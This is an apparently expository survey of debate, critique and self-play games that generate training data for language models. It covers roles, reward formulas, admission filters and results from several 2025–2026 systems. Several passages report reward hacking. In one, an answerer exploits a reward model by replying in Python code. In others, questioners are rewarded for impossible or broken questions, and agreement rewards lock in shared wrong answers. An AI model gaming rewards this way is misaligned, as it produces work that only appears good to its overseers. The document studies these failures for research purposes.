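# Debate and critique games between language models as a source of training data

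## What these games are and what training data they produce

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, comparisons between replies, or scores. People can supply all of this data, but doing so is slow and expensive. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives the growing shortage of such human-made data as the main reason to look for a substitute. Debate and critique games are one candidate. Models, often copies of a single model, take opposed roles: one writes a question, another answers it, another looks for faults in the answer, and a judge decides whether the answer stands. Developers then train on what the players wrote and the judge's decision.

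### The roles and their names

The *questioner* writes the question or task, and the *answerer* answers it. The *critic* looks for faults in the answer and states them. The *judge*, a model or a person, gives a verdict, which becomes the label (what training treats as true of an item) or the reward (a number attached to a reply). Some games also have a *verifier*, a check outside the players, such as running a program or comparing an answer with a known answer. *Ground truth* is the correct answer established independently of the players and the judge.

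The literature also uses other names for the questioner and answerer, and "proposer" can mean either. In papers on self-play, it means the questioner. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use the word in the same way. In some debate work, the proposer is the answerer because it proposes a solution. A reader who assumes the self-play meaning there will mistake a finding about answers for one about questions. *SCOPE* (2026) calls the questioner a "challenger", and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) calls the answerer a "generator" and names the two players Alice and Bob.

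Few games include every role. For example, Chen and colleagues use no critic, and Kenton and colleagues use no questioner because they take their questions from an existing set of competition-style mathematics problems.

*Self-play* is training in which copies of one model, or successive versions of it, play the roles against each other. The copies can be identical except for their instructions. Kenton and colleagues train one model under two prompts, with roughly half of each training batch coming from each role. Their game is close to a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They sample the judge's verdict eight times and reward the answerer with the fraction of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic with 1 − *r*. If the answerer gets six of the eight votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting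 a half from each would make the sum zero without changing the incentives.

Self-play does not have to be zero-sum. Chen and colleagues reward their questioner with the average of three scores: the judge's rating of the question, a score for correct formatting, and a difficulty score equal to one minus the answerer's average mark. Only the difficulty score sets the questioner against the answerer, but that is enough to make the output *adversarial training data*, meaning examples produced while one role earns reward from another's failure.

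### One exchange and the records it leaves

In an invented example, the questioner asks what an 80-euro coat costs after a shop raises its price by 25 per cent and later cuts the new price by 25 per cent. The answerer replies that the two changes cancel out, so the coat costs 80 euros. The critic objects that the rise added 20 euros, but the cut removes 25 because it applies to the raised price of 100 euros. The answerer then gives 75 euros. The judge reads the whole exchange and rules the first answer wrong and the second right.

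A *training record* is one item taken from such a game. This exchange yields four kinds.

| Record | Input to the model | What the game adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer | The coat question | The answer "75 euros" and its working |
| Preference pair | The coat question | "75 euros" as the preferred reply, "80 euros" as the rejected one |
| Critique example | The question and the answer "80 euros" | The objection that the cut applies to 100 euros |
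| Reward | The question | A number for each reply: 0 for "80 euros", 1 for "75 euros" |

All four records depend on the same verdict. If the judge had picked the first answer, the stored answer would be 80 euros, the preference pair would be reversed, a sound objection would count as a bad one, and the rewards would be swapped. A verifier could catch the mistake here by computing 80 × 1.25 × 0.75. Where no verifier exists, the error can't be detected from the records alone.

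The answerer reached 75 euros only after reading the critique. Storing that answer as a direct reply to the question trains the model to produce it at the first attempt, without a critic. This is usually the aim, but the developer has to remove any traces of the exchange ("you are right about the base") from the text. The verdict may also cover only the final answer. Kenton and colleagues have their judge decide whether that answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a right number reached by bad arithmetic gets the same reward as a clean solution.

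### How each record trains a model

*Supervised fine-tuning* makes the stored answer more probable, token by token, given the question. Critique examples work the same way, except that the input includes the faulty answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the common training methods as variants of one formula, in which every supervised fine-tuning example has a weight of 1. A wrong answer in the training set therefore counts as much as a right one.

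*Preference training* uses the pairs. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against the starting model so that the trained model does not drift too far from it. A judge's verdicts are easy to turn into pairs. In the experiments in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), one model both writes and judges candidate answers. The answers it accepts become the preferred replies, and those it refuses become the rejected ones.

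*Reinforcement learning* needs no stored answer because the model writes new replies during training. Each reply receives a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge gives the reward, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a verifier gives it.

Fresh replies seem to be worth the extra computation. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of fine-tuning on correct sampled answers, one with answers from the starting model and the other with answers from the current model during training. On two mathematics benchmarks, the versions scored similarly early in training, but the one with fresh answers later scored clearly higher. The test used a single small model, but it suggests that game transcripts become less useful for training a model as it grows less like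 the model that played the games.

A reward on its own is hard to interpret, since 0.75 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO): sample several replies to the same question and compare each with the group. The advantage of reply *i*, which sets the direction and strength of its push on the model, is

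A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the answerer tries the coat question four times and gives 75 euros once and 80 euros three times. A verifier returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right reply gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four replies are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) states that such a group contributes no gradient, and so doesn't change the model, apart from the effect of a separate penalty for departing from a reference model.

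This wastes a lot of computation. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 replies per question, and the share of questions with only correct replies rose steadily as the model learned. The system therefore samples extra questions and discards those whose replies are all right or all wrong. When this step was added, as the last in a series of cumulative changes, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. The same arithmetic applies in a game, so a questioner is useful only if it writes questions that the answerer gets right only some of the time.

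However, the formula does not measure whether a reply is correct. If a lenient judge replaces the verifier and accepts all four replies to the coat question, the update is zero, although three replies are wrong. If the judge instead accepts one fluent defence of 80 euros and rejects the rest, including the correct reply of 75, the wrong reply gets the +1.73.

In these games, the questioner's and answerer's rewards are also on different scales. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a separate average and standard deviation for each role instead of for each question. Four equal scores on one question can then still update the model, because they are compared with the answerer's scores on other questions as well.

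### Two starting points in 2018

Researchers had programs talk to each other to produce training data before today's language models existed. In *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018) created dialogues to train bots that book cinema tickets or restaurant tables. A simulated user with a goal and a temperament conversed with a rule-based system bot in formal codes such as "inform(date=tomorrow)". A grammar turned each code into a stilted sentence, which crowd workers rewrote in natural language. Two other workers checked each rewrite against the original, and the team dropped it if either objected. The whole process could take less than eight hours, and the team released 3,000 dialogues.

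Neither bot learned anything from playing, and neither tried to beat the other. The code existed before the sentence did, so each sentence was already labelled with its meaning, and the crowd workers only had to confirm that the rewriting had preserved it. In the coat exchange, by contrast, the text comes first and somebody has to work out afterwards whether it is right. The older method's dialogues, however, could follow only the paths that the simulated user's programmers had foreseen. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, traces a lineage from this work to methods in which one language model plays both user and assistant, and then to competitive methods in which it plays challenger and solver against itself.

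*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is another source of the opposed roles. It proposes a game for tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents receive a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The agents choose their own answers, and both may give the same one. Later games simplified this to one answerer and one critic. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but they treated this as an empirical claim about each setting.

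Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models. They note that after training, one can stop as soon as the agents have stated their answers. The arguments serve to produce a better reward, so that the trained model answers well alone. Many later experiments use debate only to reach a better verdict on the question at hand. These bear on training data indirectly, by showing how reliable the verdicts are. The 2018 paper also anticipated the judge model. To save human time, it proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and letting that model decide most debates.

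They could test little of this because language models were still too weak, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. In the one machine experiment, two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a fixed image classifier. The players chose their pixels by searching through possible moves, so the experiment didn't train any debaters.

### Correct labels, a better model, varied data

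Shah and colleagues already listed diversity, coverage and correct labels among their aims. Data from games between language models need to be judged separately on whether the labels are correct, whether training on the data improves the model, and whether the data are varied. Papers often report on only one of these and leave the reader to assume the others.

A judge's labels can suggest high accuracy when most of the answers are wrong. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics problems, using an answer format that kept accuracy low by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on the test set rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy, measured against reference answers withheld from the judge, stayed at about 0.20. The gap depends heavily on how many wrong answers there are to accept. It shrank to about 0.1 when the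 models reasoned step by step and got 76 to 88 per cent right. The experiment therefore shows how large the gap can be when most answers are wrong, but it is weaker evidence about strong models on easy tasks.

Correct labels do not guarantee a better model. In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge with exact comparison against the reference answers and kept the rest of the procedure. The false inflation disappeared, but accuracy rose by only 0.03. Yu and colleagues warn that a questioner can also drift towards questions the model has already mastered. These questions have correct labels and pass rates stay high, but the gains shrink.

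A model can also improve when trained on labels that are partly wrong, so an early gain is poor evidence that the labels are sound. The single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues learned only from a weaker judge's verdicts, and its accuracy on unseen problems still rose from a little under 67 per cent to a peak of about 73 before it declined. Plausibly, the judge's scattered errors partly cancel out over many examples, and the damage comes once the model finds errors it can trigger at will.

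Variety is independent of both. A thousand versions of the coat problem with different prices and percentages would have little variety, even if a verifier confirmed every answer and the model improved on a test of percentage problems. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 queries each, without giving them example queries, and used the Vendi score to estimate the effective number of distinct kinds of query in each set. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, ahead of the other models they name. The Vendi score doesn't measure whether a query has a correct answer, so a set of unsolvable questions could score well.

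Replies, like questions, can become less varied during training. *DAPO* reports that in its first runs, the sampled replies to some questions became nearly identical. If all the replies in a group are identical, a consistent verifier gives them the same reward, and under GRPO the group then contributes nothing to training, however accurate its labels are.

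## Training a questioner to write questions of useful difficulty

Under GRPO, a question that the answerer always or never gets right provides no training signal. A questioner that learns from the answerer's results could write fewer of these questions. Its reward has to rise with difficulty, but the simplest measure of difficulty, how often the answerer fails, gives impossible questions the highest score. How well a game discourages impossible questions depends largely on the source of the answerer's grades.

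### One training step in Multi-Agent Evolve

In Multi-Agent Evolve, Chen and colleagues use one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the questioner, the answerer and the judge. It is a small open model from Alibaba with about three billion parameters. The system keeps a pool of questions. In the version that scored best, the pool starts with 967 questions, without answers, from 14 existing training sets in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

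Each step starts with the questioner. Half of the time it receives a question from the pool and instructions to write a harder variant, and otherwise it writes one from scratch. The answerer then gives five answers, and the judge marks each from 1 to 10. The rubric reserves 1 to 3 for answers with any error of fact, logic or calculation, 4 to 7 for sound but incomplete answers, and 8 to 10 for answers that are right in every respect. The judge also marks the question itself. Here 1 to 3 means unsolvable, contradictory or too open-ended, 4 to 7 means ambiguous, and 8 to 10 means clear and solvable. Put on a scale from 0 to 1, the marks enter the questioner's reward:

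reward = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

Quality is the question's mark, and difficulty is again one minus the answerer's mean mark. Format is 1 if the questioner puts its question in exactly one pair of the required tags, 0.5 if it uses several pairs, and 0 otherwise. A question enters the pool if its quality is at least 0.7, but the reward formula is the same whether or not it enters.

The answerer then takes a question from the pool and answers it. Half of its reward is the judge's mark and half is a format score. The judge takes a stored question with its answer and marks the answer. At the end of the step, the system compares each reward with the average for its role and updates the model that all three roles share in one joint update.

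The judge is rewarded only for format. It gets a reward of 1 for putting a score inside exactly one pair of tags, whatever the score is. If it gives 9 out of 10 to the answer that the coat costs 80 euros, it gets the same reward as if it had given 2. This step therefore doesn't train the judge to score accurately. Its scores can also drift, because the updates that train the questioner and the answerer change the judge's weights too. The format reward is still useful because the program often falls back on a neutral value when it can't read a score. When Chen and colleagues left out the judge's training, the final average was 2.63 points lower.

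The full system raised the average score over 22 benchmarks from 55.33 to 59.87, a gain of 4.54 percentage points (reported as 4.54 per cent). Most of these scores come from a larger language model that compared the answers with reference answers, so the evaluation used ground truth even though the training did not. Fine-tuning the same model on the 967 questions with their correct answers lowered the average to 53.87. A version that started from only 16 questions, all written by the model itself, reached 58.51, so most of the gain didn't need the human-made questions. When the questioner wasn't trained, the average was 57.90, so training it added about two points, on one small model.

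### Three formulas for difficulty

The difficulty score in Multi-Agent Evolve keeps rising until the mean mark reaches zero. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use almost the same formula but cut off its end. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the questioner's reward is

1 − *s* if *s* lies between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, though the formula gives its highest reward when a question is solved only once. With ten attempts, that reward is 0.9, and a question never solved earns nothing. Because the sample is small, a question with a true success rate of 5 per cent goes unsolved about 60 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is only 0.35. The expected reward peaks at roughly 0.70, for questions with a true success rate of about 23 per cent. The formula therefore gives the highest expected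 reward to questions that are hard for the answerer but not nearly hopeless.

In Absolute Zero, Python supplies the correct answers, so the answerer may fail a question because it is hard but not because the stored answer is wrong. In the basic task, the questioner writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct answer. The answerer may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The questioner receives a reward of −1 for each rejected proposal.

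The method worked well on code models. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, trained only on programs it had written, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best competing model of that size, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the training included no mathematics problems as such. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained when trained on curated problems.

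A third formula has its peak in the middle. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward the questioner with

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is 1 at *p* = 0.5, falls to 0.6 at 0.3 or 0.7, and reaches 0.2 at 0.1 or 0.9. This matches what GRPO can use. If each answer earns 0 or 1, the variance of the rewards is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of the answers succeed and only 0.09 when one in ten does.

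In R-Zero, however, *p* measures agreement among answers rather than a success rate. The system has no verifier, so it samples ten answers, treats the most common one as correct, and defines *p* as the share of answers that match it. Using this consensus label changes what happens to bad questions.

### A sound question against a broken one

Multi-Agent Evolve can reward a broken question more than a sound one when the judge misses the flaw. The questioner's reward is the average of the judge's quality rating, a difficulty score equal to one minus the answerer's mean score, and a format score. Suppose two questions both have the right format. A sound question that the judge rates 0.9 and on which the answerer's mean score is 0.5 earns (0.9 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.80. A broken question, perhaps one with a missing quantity, that the judge mistakenly rates 0.8 and the answerer never solves earns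 (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.93.

| Questioner's reward | Sound question | Broken question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Evolve | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Absolute Zero | 0.50 | 0 |
| R-Zero's formula, if *p* were the true success rate | 1.00 | 0 |
| R-Zero in practice, with *p* as agreement among ten answers | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 |

The R-Zero rows leave out the repetition penalty, and the last one assumes that the sound question's most common answer is the right one.

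A mean score of exactly zero is a simplification, because the rubric in Multi-Agent Evolve gives even a wrong answer at least 1 out of 10. But if every answer to the broken question gets 3 out of 10, the most a wrong answer can get, the question still earns 0.83. With a mean score of zero, it would earn less than the sound question only if the judge rated it below 0.4. A judge that notices the flaw and follows the rubric rates it 0.3 at most, and a rating of 0.3 lowers its reward to 0.77. The reward therefore ranks the sound question higher if the judge notices the flaw, but only by a small margin.

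Chen and colleagues write that a difficulty reward alone could lead the questioner to produce unsolvable or ambiguous questions, and they rely on the quality mark to prevent this. Their examples leave some doubt about how reliable that mark is. One question with a high mark asks which of four mixtures is best for gargling, given that it should have no bitterness and a neutral pH. Two of the options combine salt and baking soda in similar proportions, and the question gives no clear reason to prefer either.

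Absolute Zero gives no reward for a question that is missing a quantity needed to solve it. Such questions should rarely arise there anyway, because a program with a missing quantity crashes before the solver attempts it. The drawback is that the questioner can only write tasks that a computer can run.

R-Zero would also give the broken question nothing if it could measure true success, but it measures agreement among ten answers. At least one of the ten always matches the most common answer, so *p* can't fall below 0.1. Before the repetition penalty, the broken question therefore earns nothing if all ten answers are the same and at least 0.2 otherwise. If the missing quantity leads to the same guess in five of the ten answers, the question earns the full reward. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often points to an ambiguous or badly posed question. Low agreement can help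 identify ambiguous questions whose answers scatter widely, but not those whose answers split between two readings.

There is little direct evidence on which formula trains better. On Qwen3-4B-Base, Huang and colleagues report average mathematics scores of 49.93 for R-Zero and 46.42 for Absolute Zero. The two systems also differ in subject matter and in the source of their answers, so the formula may not explain the difference in scores.

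### What happens to R-Zero's labels

R-Zero uses the answerer's most common answer to a question both to reward the questioner and as the label for training the answerer. The questioner and answerer are separate models that start as copies of one base model. In each round, the questioner trains first, while the answerer is frozen. The questioner then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the system keeps those for which three to seven of the answerer's ten answers match the most common one. Finally, the answerer trains on these questions using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a reply that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

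Suppose that six of ten answers to the coat question are 80 euros, which is wrong, and four are 75, which is right. Agreement is 0.6, so the questioner gets a reward of 0.8 before any repetition penalty, and the question passes the filter with 80 euros as its label. If the answerer splits the same way during training, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each right one about −1.22, so training makes the right answer even less common.

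This conflict is built into the design, because the questioner receives the highest reward when only half of the answers agree, and a narrow majority is weaker evidence of the truth than a broad one. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of the labels fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. These figures are estimates, because a stronger language model supplied the answers used for the check. The article links the fall to the increasing difficulty of the questions, so the answerer may still have been improving. Chengsong Huang, the lead researcher, acknowledged the decline as a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

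The answerer's scores nevertheless rose over those three rounds. In their main results, Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.57 to 49.93, although their abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 6.49 points. They also trained an answerer on questions from an untrained questioner to measure how much the questioner's training contributed.

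| Model | Before training | Untrained questioner | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

Training the questioner added nearly five points on the first model and between 1.5 and 1.8 on the others. On Qwen3-8B-Base, about two thirds of the gain came without training the questioner. A developer should test an untrained questioner with an ordinary prompt for hard questions before adding a second training loop, because the prompt alone may provide much of the gain.

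Performance eventually fell with more rounds. The 0.6B-parameter model peaked after the first round and the 4B model after the third, and larger models generally took longer to decline. Worsening labels are an obvious possible cause, but this evidence can't establish them as the whole explanation because the questions also changed from round to round.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Replies to requests for a cover letter or a travel plan can't be checked by majority vote, because they are too long to match, or with Python, because they contain nothing to run. One solution is a reward model, a model trained on preferences to predict a numerical score for how good a reply is.

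Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use a reward model to score both sides. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct plays questioner and answerer under different prompts. The answerer's reward is the reward model's score, and the questioner's reward is minus the mean score of the answers to its question. Apart from a constant, the questioner's reward is the Multi-Agent Evolve formula without the quality and format terms, and it also encourages impossible requests. The paper includes one generated request from each of three points in training. After 500 updates, the questioner asks how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to project work. After 1,000, it asks for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, for a new programming language with its compiler in under 1,000 characters.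 The answerer's replies to the last two both warn that the task may be impossible. These examples fit what one would expect from the formula, but three are too few to establish a trend.

The answerer also exploited a weakness in an earlier reward model by answering most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. In response, Kuba and colleagues added a second score, from 0 to 7, which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns based on whether the request is clear and the reply helpful. Both players receive this score on top of their other reward, so both are rewarded for sensible exchanges and the game is no longer zero-sum.

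They tested the result on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o picking the better of two replies. The opponent was always the untrained starting model. Against itself, that model wins, ties and loses equally often, so a win rate of about 33 per cent means no improvement. The zero-sum version won 40.1 per cent and the version with the quality score won 40.6, compared with 40.9 for ordinary GRPO on an existing set of instructions. Adding self-play after that GRPO training raised the win rate to 43.1 per cent with the quality score, but lowered it to 40.0 in the zero-sum version. Much of the improvement was on one subset of conversational requests, and results on another subset of chatbot-style requests got worse. Self-play came close to matching training on existing instructions. It needed no instructions, but it still depended on data because its reward model was trained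 on preference data.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a judge or reward model in training. Their questioner writes a question together with a short hint. The answerer first replies without the hint, and the system then measures how much less probable that same reply becomes once the hint is in view:

δ = average over the reply's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)].

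For the coat question, the hint that the cut applies to the raised price should make the reply "80 euros" less probable and give a large δ. If the answerer already knew which price the cut applies to, the hint would change little. Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is hard and the hint is informative, but that claim seems too strong to me.

A false hint, or one that only asks for a different style, also makes the original reply less probable. The measure therefore detects a change in the answer but not whether the change is an improvement, which has to be assumed. The mathematical guarantee for an idealised version of the method also requires the hinted answers to be better in most cases.

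Two penalties discourage the easiest ways to inflate δ. The first lowers the reward by 0.03 for every 100 characters a hint runs beyond 200. A 500-character hint therefore loses 0.09, more than the average δ among the pairs kept for training, which was 0.04 to 0.06 depending on the type of question. The second equals the share of the batch made up of near-copies of the question. The answerer then trains on preference pairs in which the hinted reply is preferred and the unhinted reply is rejected. Only pairs in the lower half of the δ range are kept, so the questioner's reward is highest for pairs that tend to be discarded. One reason for this filter is that a very large δ may mean that the hint gave the answer away.

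G-Zero produced small gains. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With R-Zero, the baseline, both models ended below their starting averages, at 32.59 and 40.89. Four of the seven scores are variants of one instruction-following test, which puts R-Zero at a disadvantage because it trains on mathematics. With the Qwen model, R-Zero's two competition-mathematics scores were higher than G-Zero's.

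### Training the judge as well

A fixed reward model also stops being useful for training once it gives all of the answerer's replies similar scores, even if the replies still differ in quality. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the questioner and answerer. The questioner's reward is one minus the judge's mean score for the answers, minus a repetition penalty. It has no term for the quality of the question, so a broken question on which every answer scores badly still gets nearly the full reward. The answerer is unlikely to train on such a question, however, because it trains only on the questions whose answers vary most in score.

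Training the judge on its own verdicts would reinforce its mistakes, so Chu and colleagues instead build pairs of replies ranked by how they were produced. In one kind of pair, they rank the answerer's reply above the questioner's attempt at the same question, because only the answerer has trained to answer. In the other, the questioner splits the question into parts, the answerer solves each part, and the questioner combines the results. They rank this combined reply above the answerer's direct one.

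These assumptions did not always hold. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to compare the replies in each pair. It agreed with 87.9 per cent of the answerer-over-questioner labels in the first round and about 66 per cent later. For the combined replies, it agreed with only 21.1 per cent of the labels in the first round, so most of those labels preferred the worse reply. Agreement passed 50 per cent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. A weak answerer also makes mistakes on the parts of a question, and combining its answers doesn't remove them. A developer could leave these pairs out of training until an outside check shows that splitting the question helps.

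Chu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. These are the results for the smaller model, with a version whose judge stayed frozen.

| Training | Benchmarks with checkable answers | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

On the 8B model, J-Zero scored 58.55 and 23.41, against 54.99 and 15.54 for R-Zero. It kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The version with a frozen judge matched J-Zero for about three rounds and then levelled off.

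The frozen judge accounts for most of the gain, 7.8 of 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of 11.2 on open-ended ones. That judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, which neither R-Zero nor G-Zero used. The difference between the table's last two rows, 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones, is therefore the fair measure of what training the judge adds. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Chu and colleagues chose each method's final checkpoint by its benchmark scores, and a method that improves for ten rounds offers more checkpoints to choose from than one that peaks after two.

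## Deciding which generated questions may enter training

A reward only gradually changes what the questioner writes, and in the meantime the answerer trains on whatever bad questions turn up. An *admission filter* is a rule that determines which generated questions may enter the training pool. Absolute Zero's checks on its programs and Multi-Agent Evolve's quality threshold are two examples. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues tested whether the filter, which they call a "data gate", or the reward does more to keep such a game stable.

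### Two places where the truth can enter

Their game is the output-prediction task from Absolute Zero. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles and is trained in both by GRPO. The questioner also states the output it expects from its program, and the answerer gives 16 replies to each question. The pool starts with 32 questions and holds up to 16,384. Each training batch mixes recent questions with older ones, so a bad question can be reused long after it enters the pool.

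Python's output can be used in the filter, the rewards, both or neither. The filter admits a question only if its program runs and gives the same output twice; without the filter, any question the system can parse enters training. The answerer receives either a truth reward, which is 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise, or an agreement reward, which depends only on how many of the other replies match its own. The questioner receives one minus the answerer's success rate over eight attempts, where success means matching either Python's output or the output the questioner claimed. Unlike the formula in Absolute Zero, this one does not set the reward to zero when every attempt fails, so the questioner receives the most for a question the answerer never solves.

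Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(x, MAX(y, 2)) gives 8 when x is 3 and y is 5. The language was new to the model, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer.

| Questioner's reward | Answerer's reward | Filter | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
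| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, the model learned in every Python run, even the one in which neither reward used Python's output. It ended every Python run performing far worse than the untrained model when the filter was off. Tests of predicting inputs and writing code showed the same pattern.

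The truth reward failed too because, without a filter, the questioner drifted towards programs whose output depends on chance or on details of the system. For example, a program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time it runs. Python's recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, so an answerer that understands the program perfectly will still usually get 0. As the pool fills with such programs, the truth reward carries less and less information.

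The small language rules this out, because its interpreter always returns the same number for the same expression. The runs with a truth reward for the answerer therefore stayed near the starting accuracy of 0.53 even without the filter. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.50 and 0.58 are hard to tell apart from 0.53. With the filter on, accuracy rose to between 0.60 and 0.63, a gain not much larger than that error. These results are good evidence that agreement rewards do damage without the filter, but weaker evidence that the filter helps the model learn.

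### What the agreement reward pays for

If *k* of *n* replies give the same answer, each of them gets a reward of *k*/*n*. Suppose the answerer gives 16 replies to a sound question, of which 10 are correct and 6 are wrong in 6 different ways. Each correct reply gets 10/16, or 0.625, and each wrong one gets 1/16, or about 0.06. Under GRPO the advantages are about +0.77 and −1.29. Rewarding correct replies with 1 and wrong ones with 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO rescales any two-valued reward that favors the same 10 replies to the same pair of numbers. This question therefore trains the answerer equally well without a known correct answer.

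If all 16 replies agree on a wrong answer, each earns the maximum reward of 16/16. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so there is no gradient to correct the mistake.

Pu and colleagues track this failure by subtracting accuracy from the average agreement reward. This gap is 1 for the unanimous wrong answer. For the sound question, the average reward is 0.41 and accuracy is 0.625, so the gap is −0.21. In the two Python runs that used an agreement reward without the filter, the gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, but it stayed low with the filter on.

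The agreement reward is higher on average for bad data than for good, but GRPO compares only replies to the same question, so a high average on one question doesn't draw the model towards it. The damage comes from the direction of each update. If 5 of 16 replies share a wrong answer and the other 11 all differ, each reply with the shared answer gets a reward of 5/16, each of the others gets 1/16, and the shared answer becomes more common. The most common answer to a sound question is often right, but when a question has no definite answer, training reinforces whatever answer the replies happen to share.

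Among the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the run that rewarded the questioner against Python's true output collapsed faster than the one that rewarded it against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that the true output steers the questioner towards clean, well-formed programs, on which replies converge most easily, so the answerer reaches a shared wrong answer sooner. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67, so rewarding the questioner against the true output was not harmful in itself.

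This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions. The questioner's formula suggests a simpler explanation. A questioner scored against the truth earns the full reward when every attempt is wrong, so the reward encourages it to repeat the questions on which the answerer consistently makes the same mistake. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The results for the small language also give the paradox little support, since the run with the truth-rewarded questioner ended at 0.38, well above the other run's 0.18.

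### How much a filter may let through

No filter that relies on judgement will catch every bad question. To imitate such a filter, Pu and colleagues let each question that failed the Python check enter the pool with a fixed probability. They tried seven probabilities from 0 to 1, using the run in which neither reward had access to the truth.

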